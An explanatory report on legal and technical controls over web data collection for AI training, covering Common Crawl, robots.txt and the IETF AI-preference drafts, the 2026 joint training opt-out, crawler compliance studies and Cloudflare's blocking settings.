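# Legal and technical control over web data collection for training AI systems

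## How does web text get into a model, and who could stop it?

Much of the text used to train the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from the web. Developers gather it with crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them. Website owners, authors, news publishers and governments have tried to limit this copying with technical tools, such as instructions to crawlers or systems that block them, and legal tools, such as terms of service, copyright suits and statutes. One common tool is the opt-out, a statement by a website or rights holder that nobody may train on its content. Whether an opt-out is legally binding depends on the country.

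Most people who use these tools want to be paid, to keep their readers, or simply to have a say. The tools also matter for safety, because a model that never trained on hazardous content might be less able to pass it on. Hazardous content is text that would help someone cause serious harm, such as detailed knowledge useful for biological weapons. How well a tool serves either purpose depends a good deal on where it acts between the web page and the finished model.

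### From a page to a model

Suppose a retired engineer publishes a page on repairing old water pumps. Her web server sends the page to any program that requests it, and eventually one of those programs will be a crawler. The crawler may belong to an AI developer, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude and runs a training crawler named ClaudeBot, or OpenAI, which runs one named GPTBot. It may instead belong to a firm that scrapes for hire (scraping is automated copying of content from websites, with or without permission), and her server's records may then contain no sign of the developer that hired it. Or it may be CCBot, which Common Crawl runs.

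Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied the web since 2008. Gil Elbaz, who had earlier sold a company to Google, founded it in 2007 for researchers who could not afford their own crawling systems. His family's foundation is still the main funder, and the staff numbers about 18. Roughly once a month, Common Crawl publishes a new crawl of about two billion pages, which anyone can download for free from Amazon's servers. Common Crawl's *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 45.5 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and 626 million addresses that its crawler, CCBot, had never visited before. Each crawl comes in several forms, including the raw pages with all their code and a plain-text version that takes up about a thirteenth of the space.

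Common Crawl is a small organisation, but it has played a very large part in AI. OpenAI reported in 2020 that most of GPT-3's training text came from filtered Common Crawl data. According to a Mozilla Foundation count that Common Crawl quotes on its own site, at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive held millions of articles from news sites that normally charge for access. He also wrote that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises the investigation. Common Crawl called the article's claims false and misleading, and it publishes a list of every legal opt-out request it has received. Whoever is right, the archive's format makes removal difficult,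 because the raw files are append-only and, by Common Crawl's own description, immutable. A page that CCBot copied in 2016 stays in the 2016 files even if the site's owner has since opted out.

A raw crawl is full of spam, menus and repetition, so the engineer's page could still be filtered out. Commercial developers tend to describe this stage briefly. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its methods. By contrast, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for Apertus, a pair of models from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The team also released the code.

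The Apertus team began with collections that others had already extracted from Common Crawl's snapshots. Makers of such collections usually deduplicate them, keeping only one copy of a page that appears in several snapshots. The team then removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt, a text file in which a website states which crawlers may visit which pages. It replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scored documents in nine languages for toxicity, and the team dropped the most toxic 5% in each language. Other classifiers graded pages for how structured and informative they were. From some of the collections, the team kept only the top third of pages, and late in training only the top tenth.

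The robots.txt step is the unusual one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that most datasets that honour these files do so only at the time of crawling, so a refusal in 2024 does not affect a copy made in 2019. The Apertus team instead applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to archived pages going back to 2013. But it checked only the sites that contributed the most text, at most two million of them, and treated a site's pages as usable if it found no file.

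The text that survives is split into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the prediction slightly better. Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. During training, the team shifted the mixture toward more mathematics, more code and higher-graded text, and in the last phase it used the best-graded code twice, so some pages in the corpus can influence the model more than others.

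After training, the model does not contain the page on pumps as a file that someone could delete. A later refusal does not remove the page from the training data either. Specification.website's guide for site owners, *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, lists expecting it to do so as a common mistake.

### Other routes for the same text

Even if the engineer blocked every crawler, her text could still reach a model through other sources. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the kinds of source the official form covers: public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 marks "yes" for all five and for "other sources".

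Some of the text is licensed. Anthropic reports commercial agreements with rights holders or their representatives, who need not be the people who wrote the text. If someone posted advice on a forum, for example, the forum's owner might be the one selling it. Anthropic also obtains private datasets from other third parties, but on its disclosure form it says only that these datasets cover "diverse domains and content types". The "other sources" are physical texts that the company acquired, so a printed edition of the advice could also end up in the training data.

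Web text can also reach a model through old archives, because Common Crawl's past snapshots and the many collections made from them stay in circulation. The English collections used to train Apertus, for instance, are partly overlapping selections from the same crawls, so a page missing from one may well be in another. Pirate libraries are another source. Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were allegedly trained on large amounts of illegal material, and they cite The Atlantic's reporting on Library Genesis, a pirate collection of books and papers.

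A text can also get into a model through copies that other people make. In a position paper for a 2024 workshop on these controls, OpenAI observed that many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, since others quote, review, remix and repost it. The point is correct, though OpenAI has an interest in making it because it weakens the idea that a developer need only respect the original site. Somebody may also paste the whole page into a chat with Claude, and if that user has agreed to share conversations for training, the page can enter the training data with the conversation.

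The hardest route to trace is synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A model trained on an engineer's web page about pump repair might produce a hundred exercises on the subject, and the next model would learn her method without having her words in its corpus. Anthropic reports that some of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5 came from Anthropic models that were never on the market.

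### Training, search and retrieval

Developers also copy pages for search indexing and retrieval, which are often confused with training. In search indexing, a company stores information about pages so that it can find them and send people there. In retrieval, a program fetches a page when a user asks a question, and a model that has already been trained uses the page to answer. Only training changes the model's parameters. A model may therefore still quote pages that a site has kept out of training, and it can use any open page to answer questions about a subject that its training didn't cover.

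Large developers use differently named programs to collect pages for different purposes. A program gives its name, called a user agent, when it requests a page, but it can give a false one. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages requested by users. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Google also separates crawlers that run automatically from fetchers that act on a user's request. A website can set different rules for each name, but if it allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search. OpenAI also warns that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, whereas Anthropic lets sites refuse Claude-User.

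As Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt*, Google's main crawler is a mixed-use crawler, meaning it collects pages for both a search index and AI. A site that blocks it loses its place in Google's results. Site owners who want search traffic but don't want their pages used for training have to let the crawler in and rely on a separate setting that Google itself applies.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are trying to agree on common definitions of AI training, AI use and search. The current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines AI training as using a file "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". "AI use" means giving the model a file as input when the user did not supply it, which is roughly retrieval. "Search" means selecting items and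 directing people to them with a link. The working group has not agreed on any of these definitions, and their boundaries are awkward. Training a model counts as search if the model only serves a search engine, but writing a summary of a page does not. Companies draw the lines differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reported that at Google the new shared training opt-out will also cover grounding, Google's word for retrieval in its Gemini products.

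A publisher whose readers now get their answers from a chatbot has a problem with search and retrieval rather than training, so even a perfect ban on training would not bring those readers back.

### Who could intervene

An author chooses where to publish and under what licence, and usually owns the copyright, but only the website's operator has a say over crawlers. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) sorts the operator's means of control into declarative ones, such as terms of service and robots.txt, and active ones, such as paywalls and selective blocking. The active ones are access controls, technical barriers that stop a program from fetching a page without permission.

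A network provider, a company that carries and protects a site's traffic, often sits between the website and the crawler. The main one is Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Its default settings can determine whether crawlers are blocked when site owners never think about them. Chowdhury describes a default scheduled for 15 September 2026 that, for sites joining Cloudflare from that day, blocks training crawlers on pages with advertising unless the owner chooses otherwise.

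Once a page has been copied, the website and its network provider have done what they can. Dataset makers such as Common Crawl then decide what to keep and what to pass on, and the Mozilla Foundation has called for dedicated intermediaries to filter Common Crawl in an accountable way. The developer comes last and sees the most, because it combines the crawled pages, licensed archives and synthetic text. It can use data filtering, which removes chosen documents or passages before training, however they were obtained.

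Courts and regulators can intervene at more than one stage of this process. A court usually acts after the copying, when someone sues, and can award damages or order a party to stop. A regulator can set duties in advance, such as disclosure, and fine those who ignore them. Both can act against a developer that websites could not have blocked, provided they have jurisdiction and someone can show what happened.

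### Four tests of a control

These people hold very different tools, and four questions help in comparing them.

1. **Does it reach every copy that matters?** A block on the engineer's own site does nothing about last year's snapshot or a repost on a forum. Which copies matter depends on the aim. A newspaper that sells today's news may be content to protect today's pages. For hazardous instructions, a handful of surviving copies may be enough to defeat the purpose.

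2. **Does it bind the developer?** Some controls only state a wish. Keller and Thomson are explicit that their vocabulary leaves the recipient free to follow a preference or not. An access control has more force, but it acts on whoever requests the page, and that may be a scraping firm whose customer feels nothing. It also stops acting on delivery. In Chowdhury's words, "Once content leaves the origin, HTTP cannot govern its use", HTTP being the protocol by which web pages travel.

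3. **Can an outsider check compliance?** A site's records can show that ClaudeBot fetched a page, but not whether Anthropic trained on it. The European summaries should help, and they have had a slow start: Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, with none from the major developers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's summary, dated ten days before that, describes its crawled sources as technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites, under endings such as .com and .org. The engineer could read all of it and still not know whether her page is in there. The European Commission accepts some of this vagueness on purpose, to protect trade secrets.

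4. **Can it be aimed at particular content?** Crawler rules work by address. They can cover a site or a folder, but not "every passage on this subject wherever it appears". Copyright attaches to particular works and protects an author's wording, whereas the danger in a hazardous text lies in the information, which anyone can put into new words. A developer's classifier can sort by subject, as the Apertus toxicity filter did, though it will also discard some harmless pages and miss some of its targets.

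## What can a website tell crawlers, and what does robots.txt leave out?

Website owners give crawlers instructions through a convention that dates from 1994, when Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed that each website keep a text file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit. He was thinking mostly of early search engines, whose crawlers could overload a small server. Both sides had reason to cooperate, since search engines needed pages to index and search brought readers to the sites.

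The robots.txt convention had no formal standard for 28 years, until the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) as RFC 9309. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

In 2023, AI companies began giving site owners new names to list in robots.txt. OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, Google added Google-Extended in September, and Apple added Applebot-Extended in 2024. Common Crawl's CCBot was much older, but many owners had no reason to list it until they learned that developers trained AI models on Common Crawl's archive.

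Google's ordinary crawlers fetch a site's pages, and Google then checks the site's robots.txt rules for Google-Extended to decide how it may use them. No crawler visits sites under that name. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes two uses that a site can refuse this way: training Gemini models, and grounding answers in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. The refusal does not cover the AI answers in Google's search results, and, according to PPC Land, it does not affect the site's search ranking. Applebot-Extended works in much the same way. Neither name appears in requests to a site, so site owners won't find it in their server logs and can't use a firewall to block it.

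### Reading a robots.txt file

Suppose the engineer with the page on water pumps now runs a small site with repair guides, unfinished drafts and a forum. She wants OpenAI to train only on the guides, and she writes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /forum/
```

Each block, called a group, lists one or more crawler names and the rules for them. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and follows only the group that contains it. If no group names the crawler, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. Within a group, the rule with the longest matching path applies. If the matching paths of an Allow and a Disallow rule are equally long, the crawler should follow the Allow rule.

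| Page | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /guides/valves.html | may fetch | may fetch | may fetch |
| /drafts/notes.html | must not fetch | may fetch | must not fetch |
| /forum/leaks.html | must not fetch | must not fetch | may fetch |

For GPTBot, the guide on valves matches both "/" and "/guides/", and the rule with the longer path applies. OAI-SearchBot may fetch the drafts, which the engineer probably didn't intend. The asterisk group doesn't apply to it because she gave it its own group, so she would have to repeat the rule about drafts there to block it. ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it follows the asterisk rules and may collect the guides and the forum for training.

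The standard also covers what happens when a crawler cannot get the file. If the server replies that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server has an error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, although after a long outage, for example 30 days, it may proceed as if there were no file. Crawlers may also use a saved copy, normally for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal can take a day to reach them.

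### What the format cannot express

The main limitation of robots.txt is that Allow and Disallow control fetching, while most people who object to AI training object to how the content is used. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that Google made the same point in an October 2026 video about the standard. Separate crawler names partly solve this, but a crawler that collects pages for several uses needs a second name, such as Google-Extended.

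A site owner also has to know the names of the crawlers she wants to refuse. The engineer forgot ClaudeBot, and next month a new company may launch a crawler she has never heard of. She could use the asterisk to refuse all crawlers and then list the ones she welcomes, but that would also turn away new search engines, archives and research projects until she heard of them and added them to her list.

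A robots.txt file applies to addresses on one site, not to works, so it has no effect on copies reposted on other sites. It also doesn't establish who owns the text. The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) warns that whoever attaches a preference to a page may have no legal right to control how the page is used.

The robots.txt standard includes no penalty for ignoring the file, and some crawlers do ignore it. Koster and colleagues also warn against using the file for secrecy, because anyone who reads a rule against "/drafts/" learns that there are drafts.

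### Signals, licences and reservations

Several groups have tried to give site owners a way to state how crawled pages may be used. With Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, an owner adds a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. A further label, `ai-input`, covers giving a page to a model to help it answer a question. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), an IETF draft from October, proposed similar preference categories for wider use. Cloudflare has the advantage of reach because it can add the line for customers whose robots.txt files it manages.

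Really Simple Licensing, which a group of web publishers and technology companies launched the same month, lets publishers add licensing terms. A line in robots.txt points to a file in which the publisher can ask for credit, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time a model uses the work in an answer. A collective can negotiate on behalf of many small sites, roughly as music royalty societies do for songwriters. The terms are easy to find, but a developer who believes the law already permits the copying has little reason to look for them.

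A World Wide Web Consortium community group developed TDMRep, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, for European copyright law, under which an opt-out can have legal effect. To opt out, a publisher sets `tdm-reservation` to 1 in a file on the site, in a page's headers or in the page's code, and can add a link to its licensing policy. Unusually, the version in the page's code stays with the page in a raw archive such as Common Crawl's, but it is lost when someone extracts the plain text.

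Several proposals are called ai.txt. The IETF draft *AI.TXT* would put AI preferences in a separate file at a fixed address, with room for licensing terms, attribution and rules for particular crawlers. Robots.txt can't comfortably hold all of this, but developers would have to start checking another file.

These formats depend on developers writing software to read them, so an owner could adopt every format above without communicating anything to a given developer. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt software discards lines it does not recognise.

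### The IETF's search for a common vocabulary

In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group, or AIPREF, to agree on one format. Its charter, published in *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement, registries of preferences and the auditing of AI training. Even if the group succeeded completely, outsiders would therefore be no better able to check whether a developer had complied.

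The group divided the work into two drafts. The vocabulary draft, by Keller and Thomson, defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse. The attachment draft, by Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, explains how to connect those preferences to pages. Gary Illyes works at Google and is also an author of RFC 9309. Under their scheme the engineer could write:

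```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /guides/ train-ai=y
```

Any crawler that follows this group may fetch the whole site, but the engineer asks that nobody train on anything except the guides. She no longer needs to know the name of every company's training crawler. Her server could also send `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` in the response headers for an individual file. If two usage statements conflict, the refusal applies, whereas if Allow and Disallow rules tie, Allow applies.

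Keller and Thomson accept only "y" and "n", so if a site owner copied Cloudflare's style and wrote `train-ai=no`, a compliant program would record the preference as unknown. The line also belongs to a group, so a crawler with its own group would miss it unless the site owner repeated it there. A preference applies only to pages that the crawler may fetch, so if the engineer shuts a crawler out completely, she has expressed no preference about training on copies that the crawler's owner finds elsewhere. A changed preference, like a new refusal in robots.txt, has no effect on a page already copied until the crawler fetches it again.

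The group aimed to finish by August 2025. That September it held a last call, the final round of comments before a draft goes up for approval, and several participants raised objections so basic that the group had to start again. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) gives the main objection, which is that AI is a technique and not a purpose. On this view, refusing AI is a bit like refusing to let anyone process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI to find and rank pages even when the user sees only a list of links, so a broad refusal could affect the search listings that many publishers want to keep.

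The disagreement had been visible over the summer. Open Future (2026), where Paul Keller works, writes that two positions on AI inference (the use of a trained model) "proved to be irreconcilable". The editors kept a broad category for inference in the draft, and the last call failed a few weeks later. I think the objection is right about search but weaker about training. A publisher who refuses training is refusing a particular result, a model built partly from its work, and the group's later definitions treat training as a purpose in its own right.

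At a meeting in Zürich, the group tried defining preferences by what a system produces. One category covered making a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Another covered AI output, and a narrower one covered search results with links and verbatim excerpts. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an automatically written account of the November meeting, describes the group as "back to square one", with new deadlines in August 2026. By March 2026 the output proposal had failed, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), and the editors had removed the most disputed terms.

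Keller and Thomson's revision of 19 August 2026 had two categories, training and search. A third category returned in the next version, in September, according to 日高 (2026) in *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*. The attachment draft had lapsed, since IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF still listed it as expired in late July. Illyes and Thomson renewed it on 19 August, and the new version expires in February 2027.

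Neither draft is a standard yet. Cooper (2026) wrote in early November, in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, that the group had nearly settled the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. Members were still arguing about the broader category of AI use.

### A shortcut from four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that does not wait for the group to finish. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had submitted it to the IETF that day as *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. An owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a use where the crawler's name would go:

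```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

This makes the method behind Google-Extended available to every company. Existing robots.txt software can read the lines, and the preference applies whichever crawler fetched the page, so the engineer need not repeat it in every group. However, Sasson explains that the asterisk group never matches this name, so a site that already turns away all crawlers would still have to add the new group to express the preference.

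By the end of October, none of the four companies had said that the signal was in use. According to Rijo, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start early that year. Anthropic has begun the work but has given no date. OpenAI promises the signal "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and will keep its existing crawler controls. On 1 March, Microsoft will stop accepting its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as a refusal of training, so site owners who rely on them must switch by then or lose their opt-out.

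*Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's plan to treat the new refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has separate rules for that name. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, so an owner who wants Gemini to cite her pages but not be trained on them still has no way to ask for that.

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit one. Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice anyway, because the companies behind it are so large. She also points out that the new signal gives website owners no matching way to allow search, even though Google and Microsoft together run almost the whole web search market.

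### Would a common refusal close the web?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and other critics argue that standards like these threaten open access to the web. Their concern extends well beyond AI companies. Researchers copy pages to study them, archives copy pages to preserve them, and people with disabilities use software that converts pages into a form they can read. The law often allows these uses without the owner's permission. If machine-readable refusals became routine, cautious universities and software makers might obey them even when the law didn't require it.

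Publishers reply that the old bargain with search engines has broken down, because AI crawlers add to their server costs while AI answers give people less reason to visit their sites. They also argue that without a clear way to refuse training, a newspaper may put everything behind a login, which would also shut out researchers and archives. A related worry raised at the working group's March meeting was that search engines might list only sites that consent to training.

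I find the publishers more convincing on training. Keller and Thomson's definition covers only models that generate content, so a historian who counts words in old news stories, or trains a classifier to sort them, would fall outside it. The critics have a better case against the wider category of AI use. Someone who cannot read a dense page might ask an assistant to fetch and simplify it, and a refusal of AI use could well cover that request. The drafts let the recipient decide when a good reason outweighs a preference. That freedom may shrink in practice because, as Cooper notes, most of the largest American and European developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow sites' machine-readable preferences.

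## Do AI crawlers obey, and can a website shut them out?

A web server logs each page request, along with the name the visitor gave and the network address it came from. Researchers can therefore test crawlers by setting up a website, forbidding them to visit it and reading the log. In these tests, the training crawlers of the largest American AI companies have mostly obeyed robots.txt, while many of the programs that fetch pages for chatbots have not. The tests provide much less evidence about crawlers that hide their identity.

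### What happens on a test site

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) monitored two small websites for six months from September 2024. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard (*) rule, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own web pages so crawlers would find them.

Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and a crawler that Meta uses for training. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, requested robots.txt and then fetched forbidden pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. The researchers could not explain that visit, because ChatGPT-User is supposed to fetch a page only when a ChatGPT user asks for it, and none of the researchers had.

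They also asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open the forbidden pages, and both companies' fetchers checked robots.txt and stopped. The team then tried about 5,000 popular apps from ChatGPT's store, some of which fetch web pages through other companies' servers, and traced the resulting visits to 23 crawlers. Only one obeyed robots.txt. Of the rest, one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually skipped the file, and 20 never requested it.

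In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues tested chatbots on five real websites whose information changes constantly and whose robots.txt files disallow the chatbots' fetchers. A chatbot could know a page's current contents only if something had read the page recently. They found that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot had reached disallowed pages, and they also recorded ChatGPT-User fetching disallowed addresses on their own server. At the time, OpenAI promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed that promise in December 2025. Perplexity says its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, and Google said the same of its own fetchers in March 2026.

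Cui and colleagues also tested models on 2,622 sentences from restricted websites and concluded that closed models had memorised 382 of them and open models 93. This is weaker evidence of disobedience, because a model could have learned a sentence from a copy made before the site restricted access, from a repost or from Common Crawl. The same study found 5,880 conflicts between a site's rules for an AI company's crawler and its rules for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so many owners may have blocked one and allowed the other.

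Bots also seem to comply less as the instructions in robots.txt become stricter, as Kim and colleagues found in a controlled study summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). That is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep a whole site out of training, since a complete refusal is the strictest instruction.

### Why the compliance figures disagree

Companies that monitor live websites publish very different figures for how often bots obey robots.txt. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots and other crawler controls, covers the first half of 2026 in its latest *State of the Bots* (2026). According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, the report's main finding is that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached pages that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User,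 Bytespider and YouBot, the crawler of the search company You.com, each did so on nearly half of the sites that had named them. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. Known Agents sells software that writes robots.txt files, so each company's figure suits its product.

Both figures could still be right. Known Agents counts bots of every kind, and ordinary search crawlers and marketing firms' crawlers make up more than 40% of the bot activity it records. AI assistants, the group closest to TollBit's page fetchers, make up under 4%. TollBit also counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator has said publicly that robots.txt does not apply to it. And a new fetcher may appear to comply only because few site owners have heard of it and written rules against it.

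The TollBit figure is mainly about retrieval, so it is easy to misread as evidence about training. One exception is Bytespider, which Liu and colleagues classify as a training crawler. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites network data in which crawling triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

False names distort all of these counts, in either direction. If a scraper identifies itself as GPTBot and ignores the rules, a careless observer will blame OpenAI. If it identifies itself as Chrome, it will probably not appear in the compliance figures at all. Researchers can detect the first kind of false name by comparing the scraper's IP address with the addresses the company publishes, but not every company published them when Liu and colleagues ran their test. For ClaudeBot, they had to check whether other people had seen the same name coming from nearby addresses.

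A company may also run disguised crawlers alongside its declared ones. In August 2025, as Chowdhury recounts, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared crawler names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that refused its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the finding, and Cloudflare, like TollBit, sells protection against crawlers. Still, the accusation shows why a named crawler's compliance is weak evidence about the rest of its owner's crawling.

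### How a network recognises a crawler

The engineer with the page on water pumps could refuse to send it to crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. She could set this up on her own server, but many website owners leave it to a content delivery network such as Cloudflare's.

A network can most easily check the name a visitor gives. A rule against "GPTBot" stops every visitor that uses that name. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused visitors using two of Anthropic's crawler names, and that the sites were reacting only to the name. A crawler using a browser's name would have passed that check.

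IP addresses are harder to fake than the name a crawler gives. If OpenAI publishes the addresses that GPTBot uses, a network can reject any request that claims to be from GPTBot but comes from a different address. A cryptographic signature is better proof. The crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the network checks the signature against the operator's published public key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, even if they send the request from one of the crawler's addresses.

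These methods identify crawlers whose operators want them to be recognised. To detect the rest, a network has to look at how fast a visitor moves between pages, which pages it opens and whether its browser has the small technical features of a real one. It can then return an error, set a puzzle or serve fake pages that waste the crawler's time, as Cloudflare's Labyrinth tool does.

A crawler that poses as a person is hard to stop because it can use the same software as a person. An earlier edition of TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes AI browsers that appear in a site's logs as Chrome, load pages as a reader would and solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also turn away readers with unusual browsers or software that helps them read. A scraper collecting text for training also needs each page only once, so the filter has to block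 every attempt.

Despite these limits, blocking is common, and surveys of robots.txt miss much of it. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites under an ordinary browser's name and under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. 1,433 sites treated the crawlers differently, and only 35 of those named the crawlers in robots.txt. The true number was probably higher, because another 1,487 sites blocked the researchers' tool under every name.

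Refusals of that kind can distort a survey's results. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) used a program to request the robots.txt files of 10,000 popular sites in November 2026, and 715 sites refused to send the file. AnswerIndex first counted those sites as refusing every crawler, which put the share of sites blocking GPTBot at 25.2%. It later left them out, because the robots.txt standard treats such a refusal like a missing file, and the share fell to 16.8%. A site that blocks AnswerIndex's program may or may not block GPTBot, so the share of sites that refuse GPTBot by any method is uncertain.

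Small website owners have much less control. In a survey of 203 professional artists by Liu and colleagues, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and about 75% said they would like to disallow AI crawlers once they knew they could. Yet of 293 artists whose sites ran on Squarespace, a website builder with a simple button for disallowing AI crawlers, only 17% had used it. The button changes only robots.txt, though Squarespace promises in its label that nobody will scan the site to train AI models. Because so few people change their settings, the defaults chosen by website builders and networks matter a great deal.

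### Cloudflare's rules from 2024 to 2026

Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in July 2024, according to The Decoder. That October, Liu and colleagues found that only 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose settings they could determine had turned it on.

In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites, though owners could choose to let them in. It also launched a trial of pay-per-crawl, which lets a site owner set a price for each request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price and the error code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare sends the page, collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

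Pay-per-crawl works only with crawlers that identify themselves, and a developer that can find the same text in Common Crawl has little reason to buy it. A price per visit is also a crude measure of value, since one page may help answer thousands of questions while another is never used. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare shifted towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content in an answer. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes another tool announced that month that lets site owners charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for access to pages and data.

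The main change that July was a new way of classifying bots. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sorted AI crawling into three classes: Search, Training and Agent. The Agent class covers bots that act for a user in real time. A bot can belong to more than one class if it does several kinds of crawling.

Cloudflare planned two changes for 15 September 2026. The first was that its default block on new sites' advertising pages would cover Agent bots as well as Training bots, on the assumption that owners want people to see those pages. According to Search Engine Journal, the same defaults would apply to existing free customers who had not changed their settings. The second was that Cloudflare would block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which collect pages for both search and training, on any site that had chosen to block training, including sites that had used the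 old button. A site whose owner had pressed that button in 2024 to keep out GPTBot could therefore lose its place in Google's results unless the owner opted out in time.

Cloudflare retreated before the date arrived. In August it introduced a tool that writes a site's preferences into robots.txt and an option to disallow training without blocking the mixed-use crawlers. On 15 September this became the setting "Disallow AI Training", which Rijo (2026) describes in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. Site owners now have four choices:

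| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | may enter | may enter |
| Disallow AI Training | blocked | may enter, with a request not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | blocked on those pages | blocked on those pages |
| Block | blocked | blocked |

Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites were blocking AI training in September 2026 and that Cloudflare converted those blocks to the new setting. Fewer than 1% were blocking search. In 2024, 5.7% of popular sites had switched on the old button, but the two groups of sites differ, so comparing the figures gives only a rough indication of growth.

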